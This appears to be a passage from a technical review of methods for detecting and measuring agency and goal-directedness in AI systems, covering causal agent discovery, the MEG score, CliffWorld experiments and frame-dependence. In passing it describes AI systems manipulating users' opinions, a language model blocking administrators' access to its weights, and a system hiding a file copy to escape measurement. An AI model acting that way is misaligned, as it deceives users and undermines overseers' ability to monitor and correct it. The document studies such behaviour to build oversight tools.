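The fifth assumption is reasonable in a simulator, where a programmer can rewrite any rule, but much less so when one of the variables is a person's opinion. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it and we observe it only through the variable it governs. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that its main value does not lie in a "magical algorithm" that lists every agent in an environment, which was "not possible, at least not yet". He thought that knowing which experiment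 would settle the question was enough to make informal arguments more precise. That position is more modest than the paper's claim to discover agents "from empirical data", but it is easier to defend, because we can do a thought experiment without being able to change anyone's opinions.

Someone who only wants to find a particular decision, and can tolerate false alarms, needs less than the five assumptions. The model must include the utility or a variable on a causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make some change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. These conditions are much closer to what a developer could arrange for a real system.

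Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, raised a different problem in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary. Before the procedure can start, someone has to decide which variables are object-level and which are mechanisms. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt's reply was that repetition provides a natural division, as with the slot machines, and that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. That works for behaviour that recurs, but some of the actions that most worry safety researchers might happen only once. Leventov added that agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event. A language model that reads a note halfway through a task may do just that, and the line between a round and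 the rule behind it then becomes hard to draw. (The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the first place.)

### A recommender that predicts its users

Thinking through the experiments can correct a diagram even if nobody carries them out. Kenton and colleagues apply the method to systems that recommend articles or videos. Such a system might get more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. As a remedy, Everitt and others proposed in 2021 to give the system a utility based on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than her actual clicks. In their diagram, the recommendation $D$ affects the user's later opinion $H_2$, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the predicted clicks $U$. They concluded that the system had no incentive to control her opinion and considered the design safe.

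Whether they were right depends on where the predictions come from, which the diagram does not show. Developers commonly train a click predictor on data from past users. Suppose crime stories make people anxious, and anxious people click on more crime stories. Past clicks reflect this, so the predictor scores crime stories high and the recommender learns to show them. If the stories had bored people instead, the predictor would have learned to score them low, and the recommender would have learned to show something else.

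An experimenter would therefore find an arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde U$ and another from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The recommender's policy adapts, through the predictor, to how its recommendations change people. We can interpret this adaptation as trying to influence them, by Kenton and colleagues' criterion. If the developers had made predictions that did not depend on how people react to recommendations, the arrow from $\tilde H_2$ would be missing and the original conclusion would stand. Leventov drew the system's graph differently, but agreed that the arrow is not inevitable, since predicted clicks could come from a fixed formula.

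The purpose check prevents the experimenter from mistaking the predictor for an agent. Predicted clicks affect nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the prediction rule still responds to how people react. The arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde U$ is therefore not terminal. But the game graph leaves out arrows between mechanisms, so this one disappears when the experimenter applies Algorithm 2. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a game graph is reliable for analysing incentives only when no arrows point to the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They consider this condition often reasonable, but it fails for the recommender.

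In a third group of systems, a human can override an agent's actions. These systems show why a diagram should not represent a policy as an ordinary decision. An earlier diagram did so, which could suggest that the agent sees, before acting, whether a human has overridden it. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the state of its environment, but an arrow runs from the rule for overriding to the agent's policy. A system could therefore learn to take human overrides into account in general without observing one before it acts.

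### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses an action $A$ and a critic that predicts how much reward each action would bring. The action changes the state of the world $S$, which determines the actual reward $R$. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor's utility as $Y$, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is

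$$W = -(R - Y)^2,$$

which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether incentive diagrams were reliable, because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system shows the critic as the only agent. The diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although in any practical sense it is trying to influence both.

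Suppose, for example, that the actor can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 2 and the right button gives a reward of 5. The critic has learned to predict this, and the actor presses the right button. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. If she holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps pressing the right button, so there is no arrow from $\tilde S$ to the actor's policy. If she holds the actor's policy fixed instead, the critic lowers its prediction for the right button to 2, so there is an arrow from $\tilde S$ to the critic's policy. If both can adapt, the critic changes its predictions and the actor switches buttons.

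Terminal arrows run from $\tilde Y$ to the actor's policy and from $\tilde W$ to the critic's. These two arrows are not connected, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents. Christiano's diagram was wrong because it left out the actor.

The correction only partly solves the problem. The available method for analysing incentives applied only to diagrams with one agent, so it could not be used to determine what the actor and critic were jointly trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that a coarser diagram, in which a single agent acts, changes the state and receives the reward, gives the expected answer. They also called this diagram accurate, but did not prove that merging the two agents was legitimate.

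### Agents that the procedure merges or misses

The procedure sometimes merges agents when it shouldn't. In an assistance game, a human knows what she wants, and a robot tries to work it out from what she does. They take turns acting and share a single utility, which breaks the first assumption of Theorem 1. Terminal arrows run from that utility to all of their policies, so Algorithm 2 attributes every decision to one agent. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows are correct and only the grouping is wrong. They suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers between decisions might separate the human and the robot. The difference matters for safety because the robot can be wrong about what the human wants, while a single agent that knew her preferences could not.

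The procedure can also miss an agent whose decision has no directed path to its own utility. Suppose a supplier decides how well to make a part, and good parts cost the supplier no more to make than bad ones. The buyer has to order before seeing the part. In any one round, quality affects only the buyer's satisfaction, while the order affects both that satisfaction and the supplier's income. A supplier with a policy of making good parts may still earn more, because the buyer learns of the policy and orders more. But when the experimenter holds the buyer's policy fixed, quality makes no difference to the supplier's income, so the supplier has no reason to adapt. The experimenter therefore finds no terminal arrow and marks both the supplier's decision and its income as chance variables.

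Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit this kind of influence. A system that people or other programs deal with repeatedly could have good reason to, since it may benefit more from a reputation for acting in a certain way than from any particular action.

### Groups that act as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the missing argument for the single-agent diagram of the actor and critic. They count a coarse model as valid if it predicts the same results as the detailed model whenever someone makes corresponding changes to the mechanisms of both. They prove that the single-agent diagram meets this standard and that its agent maximises the actual reward, even though the actor's own objective depends only on the critic's predictions and the critic's only on accuracy. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that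 networks of AI systems could likewise form an agent whose goals and capabilities differ from those of every member.

They also let the modeller choose a standard of rationality. Under one alternative, an agent selects its policy assuming that others will adapt to it. This would describe the supplier better than the original assumption that each agent responds to fixed policies.

Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, any variable counts as an agent whose utility is the same whatever happens, because every policy is then optimal. To exclude this trivial case, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, responds to some change in the other mechanisms.

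They used this definition to prove a limit on how agency can emerge. If the parts that make up a coarse variable never change their rules, and the coarse model preserves everything the parts observe, then the coarse variable cannot be a non-trivial agent. The condition about observations matters because leaving out details can make a fixed rule seem to change. For example, a frozen policy that runs towards any cheese it sees always follows the same rule. But if the coarse model recorded only that some cheese was visible, and not where it was, the policy would seem to change whenever someone moved the cheese.

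Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country pollutes. They altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a publicity campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new level of pollution $q_c$ by treating the country as a single agent with the utility

$$A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2,$$

where $Q$ is the total pollution of all five countries. A neural network learned how changes in citizens' preferences translated into changes in their country's. As a baseline, the researchers predicted that pollution would stay as it was before the change.

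| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median (the middle vote wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen decides, by lot) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

On this evidence, a country that uses either of the first two methods behaves much like a single agent, and a country with a random dictator does not. But the test may partly measure predictability. Any set of pollution levels can be made the countries' best responses to one another by setting $A_c = 2B_c q_c + 2D_c Q$. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore fit any predictable voting method, whether or not the countries resembled agents. It could not fit a lottery, because nobody can predict who will win. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept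 and kept its assumptions deliberately simple.

### Looking for agents without intervening

Attempts to find agents automatically in data have mostly avoided experiments. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) looks for boundaries in unlabelled recordings from a simulation. His program groups variables that carry information about one another. It then checks whether each group's inputs and outputs form a Markov blanket, meaning that the group's internal variables are nearly independent of the outside world once those inputs and outputs are known. If the check fails, the program tries again with fewer groups.

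In Zarncke's simulations, agents that interacted or shared resources soon merged into one, which is a problem for counting agents. He also found that separate systems that do exactly the same thing count as one agent, such as solar panels that all respond to sunlight in the same way. This example raises a more basic difficulty, because a panel with a fixed response to sunlight would not adapt if its actions had different effects. A boundary of this kind can therefore surround something that fails Kenton and colleagues' test. Zarncke considers their interventions promising but beyond the scope of his work, and notes that people also recognise agents by prodding them to see if they evade. His method does not yet find agents in real-world data.

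Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, use one agent as a template for recognising another. They trained one program to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and a second to reach the grid's lower-left edge. They built an observer that started from the food-collector's network and watched the edge-seeker alongside a decoy that moved at random. They did not label which of the two was pursuing a goal. The observer tried to model the behaviour it saw as that of an agent somewhat like the food-collector but with different values. After 35 episodes, it could play the edge game far better than a random walker and nearly as well as the edge-seeker, so it had evidently learned from the edge-seeker rather than the decoy.

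This was a small test, with one agent, one decoy and a template that the researchers chose for its similar structure. The decoy was also easy to rule out because it moved randomly, which doesn't look like pursuing a goal. A decoy that followed a fixed route to the lower-left edge would have been a harder test.

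## How can goal-directedness be measured by degree?

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how the experimenter labels the variables. For example, it can find an agent in a diagram of a mouse and its cheese if some variables are marked as mechanisms, but it finds none if the same causal structure is drawn without those marks. MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt criticise this arbitrariness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and propose a score that needs no such labels. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

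### A mouse that sees the cheese

Their example uses a mouse on a firm floor, unlike the earlier mouse on ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse can see which. It runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, so the mouse's expected utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

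To calculate the score, we first need to know what behaviour to expect from a mouse that is after cheese. We could predict that it always runs the right way, but then a single mistake would refute the prediction. MEG instead allows for every level of competence. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, we find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. Entropy measures this randomness:

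$$H(\pi) = -\sum_d \pi(d) \ln \pi(d)$$

Entropy is 0 when the choice is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know, since any other would add an assumption. Brian Ziebart later extended this principle to sequences of decisions to infer goals from behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies Ziebart's method to large populations of agents, describes the result as "the least biased explanation of the data".

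For a single decision, these least committed policies all have the same form:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]}}$$

Here $s$ is what the mouse sees, $d$ is what it does, and $\beta$ is a number called the rationality parameter. When $\beta$ is 0, the policy is completely random. As $\beta$ grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably, and when $\beta$ is negative it favours bad actions. Setting $\beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ gives a probability of running to the cheese of

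$$\frac{e^{\ln 2}}{e^{\ln 2} + e^{-\ln 2}} = \frac{2}{2 + 0.5} = 0.8,$$

which matches the mouse.

The second step is to see how well this policy predicts what the mouse does. We take the logarithm of the probability that it gives to each action, and average over the mouse's actual behaviour:

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

No other value of $\beta$ gives a higher average. With $\beta = 1$, for example, the model predicts that the mouse will succeed 88% of the time, and the average falls to −0.53.

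Finally, we subtract the score for blind guessing, which is $\ln \tfrac12 = -0.69$:

$$\text{MEG} = -0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$$

A mouse that always runs to the cheese is perfectly predictable. Its average is $\ln 1 = 0$, so its MEG is 0.69.

With several decisions, we add up the same difference for each one. In full,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\; E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\ln \pi^*(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right],$$

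where $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\text{Pa}_D$ is whatever directly influences the decision $D$, $n_D$ is the number of options, and $\pi^*$ ranges over the least committed policies for the utility function $U$.

The score can be read as evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese rather than acting at random. Each run of the imperfect mouse adds 0.19, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of pursuing cheese. After 20 runs the total is about 3.85, or odds of 47 to 1. Twenty runs of the perfect mouse would give odds of about a million to 1.

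Longer tasks need more calculation because the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision and assumes the system is equally imperfect at every decision. If the system achieves more utility than the model policy, they raise $\beta$, and if it achieves less, they lower it. For the mouse, $\beta = 0$ gives the model an expected utility of 0, which is too low, and $\beta = 1$ gives 0.76, which is too high. The search settles at $\beta = 0.69$, where the model and the mouse both achieve 0.6. There is only one peak, so the search cannot get stuck at the wrong value.

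In tasks of this kind, the score for a known goal depends only on how much utility the system achieves. A mouse that always finds cheese on the left but only 60% of the time on the right succeeds 80% of the time overall, so its MEG is 0.19, the same as that of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on each side. The score therefore converts success into a measure of how hard it would be to do so well without aiming at the goal. It cannot separate a lack of interest from a lack of ability, so a hungry mouse with a poor sense of direction may get the same score as a well-fed one that wanders about. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* identifies this as a general problem for measures based on behaviour.

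### What the proofs guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG has three desirable properties. First, it does not change if we multiply every utility by the same nonzero number or add the same amount to each. Those choices are arbitrary, so they should not affect the measure. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, Ziebart's formula gives the perfect mouse's behaviour an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling all the utilities raises this to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted cheese more. MEG avoids this problem because it fits $\beta$ separately for each utility function, so doubling the utilities just halves $\beta$.

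Second, MEG lies between 0 and the sum of $\ln n_D$ over all decisions. A completely random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one gets the maximum. If two of four actions are equally good, a system that always picks one of them scores $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = 0.69$, half the maximum of 1.39, because a random choice would do as well half the time. The maximum also grows with the length of the task. For example, ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9. Comparing raw scores from tasks of different lengths therefore can't show that one system is more goal-directed than another.

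Third, a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. If the mouse's utility depended only on tomorrow's weather, every policy would have the same expected utility. The random policy is the least committed of these, so assuming that the mouse wants rain predicts its behaviour no better than guessing.

The first property has the odd consequence that a goal and its opposite get the same score, because multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, just like one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They also describe a simple alternative, which makes the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses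 a different measure that is negative in the same cases.

Whether the sign matters depends on the purpose. Someone searching for dangerous systems would want to notice one that reliably does the opposite of what people want. But the unsigned score can hide a failure to adapt. A thermostat that controls a heater gets the maximum score for keeping the room at the right temperature. It still gets the maximum if an air conditioner replaces the heater, because it then always picks the worse setting. A signed score would flip from positive to negative.

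A high score can also reflect luck. Suppose the rock in the pipe could have been any of ten sizes, and only its actual size stops the flow. If we treat the size as a decision, the rock gets the maximum score of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, MEG doesn't depend on what would happen in a wider pipe.

### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MEG uses a set of candidate utility functions and takes the highest score any of them achieves. The candidates can be all possible utility functions over some chosen target variables, such as the users' later preferences. In the mouse example there are effectively three candidates, in which the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or doesn't care.

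Target variables can include things the system doesn't control. Suppose a robot fetches tea or coffee, as instructed, and people ask for each equally often. If the only target is the drink, the robot appears to choose at random and scores 0. If the targets are the drink and the instruction, the candidates include a utility function that rewards a match, and the robot scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. If a system's decisions are connected to a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. For example, if the weather and the sprinkler affect Mr Jones's lawn only through the moisture in the soil, his MEG for soil moisture must be at least as high as his MEG for green grass. The proof gives each level of moisture a utility equal to the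 expected utility of the grass it produces, so the two utility functions rank all of his policies identically.

This is useful for safety because an investigator doesn't have to wait for a long plan to succeed. In the paper's example, a system that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This is guaranteed only if tomorrow's variables include every route by which the system could affect next week. If the system has hidden a copy of a file and nobody recorded the copy, the guarantee no longer applies. MEG also doesn't show whether Mr Jones wants moist soil for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' value check would show this by cutting the grass off from the soil.

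### Cliffs and goals

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner, and the goal is the top right corner. The top row between them is a cliff, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the program one square further up than its move would take it. The program gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated MEG for the true reward and for an unknown utility function. In the second case, they used a small neural network to search for a utility function that explained the behaviour well.

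In the first experiment, they took a good policy and replaced a proportion of its moves with random ones:

| Proportion of random moves | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random. The tiny rise at the end of the middle column may come from the missing sign. A program that moves mostly at random but drifts towards the goal also drifts along the cliff, so it could do slightly worse than one that moves entirely at random. The difference between the two columns is larger. Even with only one random move in ten, the true reward explains the behaviour far less well than a utility function learned by the network. Random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of reward under the true reward function, and the network can presumably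 find a utility function that penalises them less.

In the second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured an optimal policy for each size:

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true-reward score falls by about half as the goal grows, because more policies do well and doing well is therefore weaker evidence of goal-directedness. It rises a little between three squares and four, although the paper describes a decrease. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks as if only those squares are the goal.

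The top row also shows a weakness of the search. If the network could represent the true reward and always found the best explanation, its score would be at least 37.8. Its average was 34.3 because a search over neural networks can stop at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat these scores as lower bounds.

### Access, computing power and the choice of variables

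Recordings of a system's behaviour are enough to estimate how well a given model predicts that behaviour, but not to calculate MEG. Calculating MEG also requires knowing what other policies would have achieved, so the investigator must be able to run them in the same environment. This is easy in a gridworld but may be impossible for a system that deals with real customers. The calculation may also be infeasible when there are many variables. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop and describe them as preliminary.

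The choice of variables can make a MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) score meaningless. If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. "Measuring Goal-Directedness", which introduced MEG, therefore sees little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the investigator leaves out the variable the system is optimising, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on how finely the variables are described. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese can score at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if we record its choice as "towards" or "away", but up to $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ if we record eight directions. The paper concludes that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a low score does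 not show that a system lacks goals.

The most serious limitation for safety is that MEG describes a system only in the circumstances where someone has measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour well during testing may also be a spurious one that happens to match the real goal there. The paper suggests calculating MEG after interventions as well, as in Kenton and colleagues' tests, but leaves this to future work.

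Even knowing a system's goal would not always be enough to predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Among the patients it learned from, treatment 1 gives a good outcome 60% of the time and treatment 0 gives one 40% of the time, so it chooses treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the existing data equally well:

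| Causal model | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned. Even an observer who knows that the AI aims for good outcomes, and that it was right about how both treatments affected the original patients, might be unable to predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues also derived a condition under which an observer can rule out some decisions. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in the old data. High scores in ordinary situations are therefore least informative about rare situations, which are often the ones that safety researchers worry about.

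### No cheese and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG on a series of difficult cases involving mice. In one, a mouse lives in a grid with no cheese. Since no strategy can succeed, all strategies are equally good, and moving at random is an optimal way of pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

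The zero-influence property resolves this, because the mouse's MEG for cheese is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so it shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But MEG compares two predictions, rather than comparing a system with the best available behaviour, and a score of 0 means that assuming the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. That score is correct for this grid, but it reveals little about what the mouse wants, since a starving mouse that searches every corner for cheese also scores 0. An experimenter would have to put cheese in the grid to find out whether the mouse wants it.

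In another grid, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the zero-influence property covers this case, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states along the way. As stated, the property requires that the decisions have no causal path to the utility. But its proof relies only on all policies achieving the same expected utility, which is true here, so the score is again 0. If the investigator instead chose the mouse's route as the target variable, a mouse that always went left would score highly for the goal of entering the black hole from the left, so they are partly right that the result depends on how someone formalises the situation.

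### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might be just as happy to claim the cheese now and eat it later. A tennis player may likewise want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They compare the mouse to a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. A safety researcher would want to know whether the model aims to block access or only to finish a job that the administrators might interrupt.

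Experiments can settle some of these questions. We could offer the mouse a different cheese, or give the model a job that nobody would want to interrupt. But experiments can never test every distinction, and MEG gives no extra weight to the broader or simpler goal when several fit. In CliffWorld, the optimal policy for four goal squares scored 18.9 for its real goal and 35.4 for an unknown one, apparently a narrower goal that nobody had given it. An investigator who trusted the higher score would expect the policy to ignore the other goal squares. She might be right as long as it starts in the same corner, but if she moved it closer to a different goal square, it would probably go there, because it is optimal for all four.

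MacDermott and colleagues stop the goal from simply copying the behaviour by keeping the system's own actions out of the target variables. They mention that one could instead penalise complex utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do. This penalty might help in CliffWorld if the broader goal were simpler to describe, but it would not help with the cheese, since "this piece" is no more complicated than "any piece".

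### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in a grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. A causal model of this situation contains a loop, because each decision influences the other. The usual way of calculating probabilities in a causal model does not work with loops, so they argue that MEG cannot handle agents that influence each other.

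The loop comes from their description, because neither mouse can respond to a choice that the other is still making. Diagrams of games with several agents have no loops by definition, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* explains. A loop can appear only in a separate graph that shows which agents' best policies depend on other agents' policies. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model. MEG measures a policy that a mouse already has, so we can treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) shows both options in an example about military deterrence, treating an adversary's decision to attack first as a chance event with known probabilities and then as the choice of a second agent with its own utility.

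Treating the second mouse as part of the environment allows for bluffing. If the second mouse tends to follow the first, the first can gain by setting off in the wrong direction, and a model policy that accounts for this would predict the bluff. But the first mouse's MEG then depends on the second's habits. If the second mouse starts reaching the cheese first every time, the first gets nothing whatever it does, and its MEG drops to 0 even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

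The remaining objection is mainly about computation. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating the other agents as fixed avoids solving for everyone's best policy at once, but the model policies still have to cover long sequences of moves and responses. Scoring an AI system that deals with thousands of people and other AI systems would therefore require large simplifications, and the score would be out of date once the others changed their behaviour.

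### Looking inside, or running a simulation

Looking for goals inside the system would avoid some of these difficulties, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that it would work. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they take to suggest that very different weights can serve the same goal. This result is weak evidence against looking inside systems in general. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, their weights must contain the information needed to tell them apart, and a better method might find it.

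They propose instead to run AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, where observers could see whether a system persists when blocked or respects the group's norms, without first specifying a goal. They accept that some researchers will keep using scores like MEG as practical tools, and they do not call the scores fundamentally misguided. Simulations have a similar weakness, though, because someone has to decide what to include and which outcomes to record.

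## Does the verdict depend on how the observer describes the system?

A low MEG score may mean only that the investigator left out the variable the system was pursuing. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure agency without making such choices. They call a set of these choices a reference frame, and argue that a system is an agent only relative to one. Rajcic and Søgaard also concluded that goal-directedness is not objective, but Abel and colleagues extend this claim to the other requirements of agency.

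Abel and colleagues start from a definition that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009, in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A frame therefore contains four choices: where the boundary runs, which variables to use in tracing causes, what counts as meaningfully having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

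### Four choices about a thermostat

We can draw even a thermostat's boundary in more than one place, and the choice changes what the thermostat aims at. Suppose someone has set the dial to 20 degrees. If the dial is inside the boundary, the thermostat aims at 20 degrees. If the dial is outside, its position is an input, and the thermostat aims to match whatever the dial shows. Abel and colleagues give the example of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We could draw the boundary around the whole network or around only its last few layers, in which case the earlier layers are part of the environment. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that this choice can change important quantities, including the program's optimal policy.

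To be the source of its actions, a system must do more than be moved by outside forces. A bird flapping its wings qualifies, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Whether the thermostat qualifies depends on how many of the earlier causes the model includes. The heating starts with the switch if the model contains only the switch, the heater and the room, but it starts with the resident who turned the dial if the model includes her too.

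Any system can seem to have a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour. An observer needs some principle for ruling out such goals, and the choice of principle affects the verdict on a working thermostat. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, whereas MEG gives it the maximum score.

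A thermostat turns the heater on when the room cools. Whether an observer calls it adaptive depends on whether they count any such response as adaptation or, like Kenton and colleagues, require a change in the rule it follows. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

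One could object that moving the boundary just changes which system is being judged. A thermostat and a thermostat with its designers are different systems, and it isn't strange if only one of them is an agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. But a similar objection applies to adaptation. Responding to the temperature and changing the rule for responding are different properties, and everyone can agree that the thermostat has only the first. The objection is weaker for the source of action and the goal, because two observers can ask the same question about the same system and disagree because they included different things in their models.

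### Leaving a variable out

Kenton and colleagues concede that the verdict of their causal procedure depends on how the observer describes the system. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a workshop builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. Three modellers study the same situation, but two of them leave something out.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
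|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The blueprint is therefore a decision, and the thermometer is only a means to a correct reading. The second modeller leaves the blueprint out of her model. She finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision. The third modeller leaves out correctness, so the designer seems to draw the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake.

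The modellers do not contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism variable means different things in the first two models. In the first, it is the workshop's rule for turning blueprints into thermometers. In the second, it is how often each kind of thermometer gets built, which includes the designer's influence. In general, if a modeller omits a utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities, and if she omits a decision, it labels that decision's direct effects as decisions.

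Abel and colleagues cite this work for a stronger claim, that a modeller can find an agent with one plausible choice of variables and none with another. The thermometer example doesn't show that, since all three modellers find exactly one agent and disagree only about which variable is its decision or which is its utility. A modeller who included only the thermometer would find no agent, but few people would call that a plausible model of the situation.

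### The observer's prior

Orseau and colleagues called their proposal "a relative definition of agency" from the start. With equal starting probabilities, the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon had odds of 944 to 1 in favour of being an agent. An observer who began by thinking that only one system in a thousand is an agent would end up with a probability of

$$\frac{0.001 \times 944}{0.001 \times 944 + 0.999} \approx 0.49.$$

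This sort of disagreement is not very serious, because further evidence of the same kind would soon bring the two observers together.

The choice of which goals and rules to consider matters more. In the run where the triangle switched balloons, an observer who assumes that agents never change goals would favour the device description by about a trillion to one, while an observer who allows for changes would favour the agent description by about 700 trillion to one after watching the same moves. The second observer's agent description also predicted those moves far better than either of the first observer's descriptions did, which gives the first observer a reason to change her assumption. But this comparison could not help her identify a goal that neither observer had listed.

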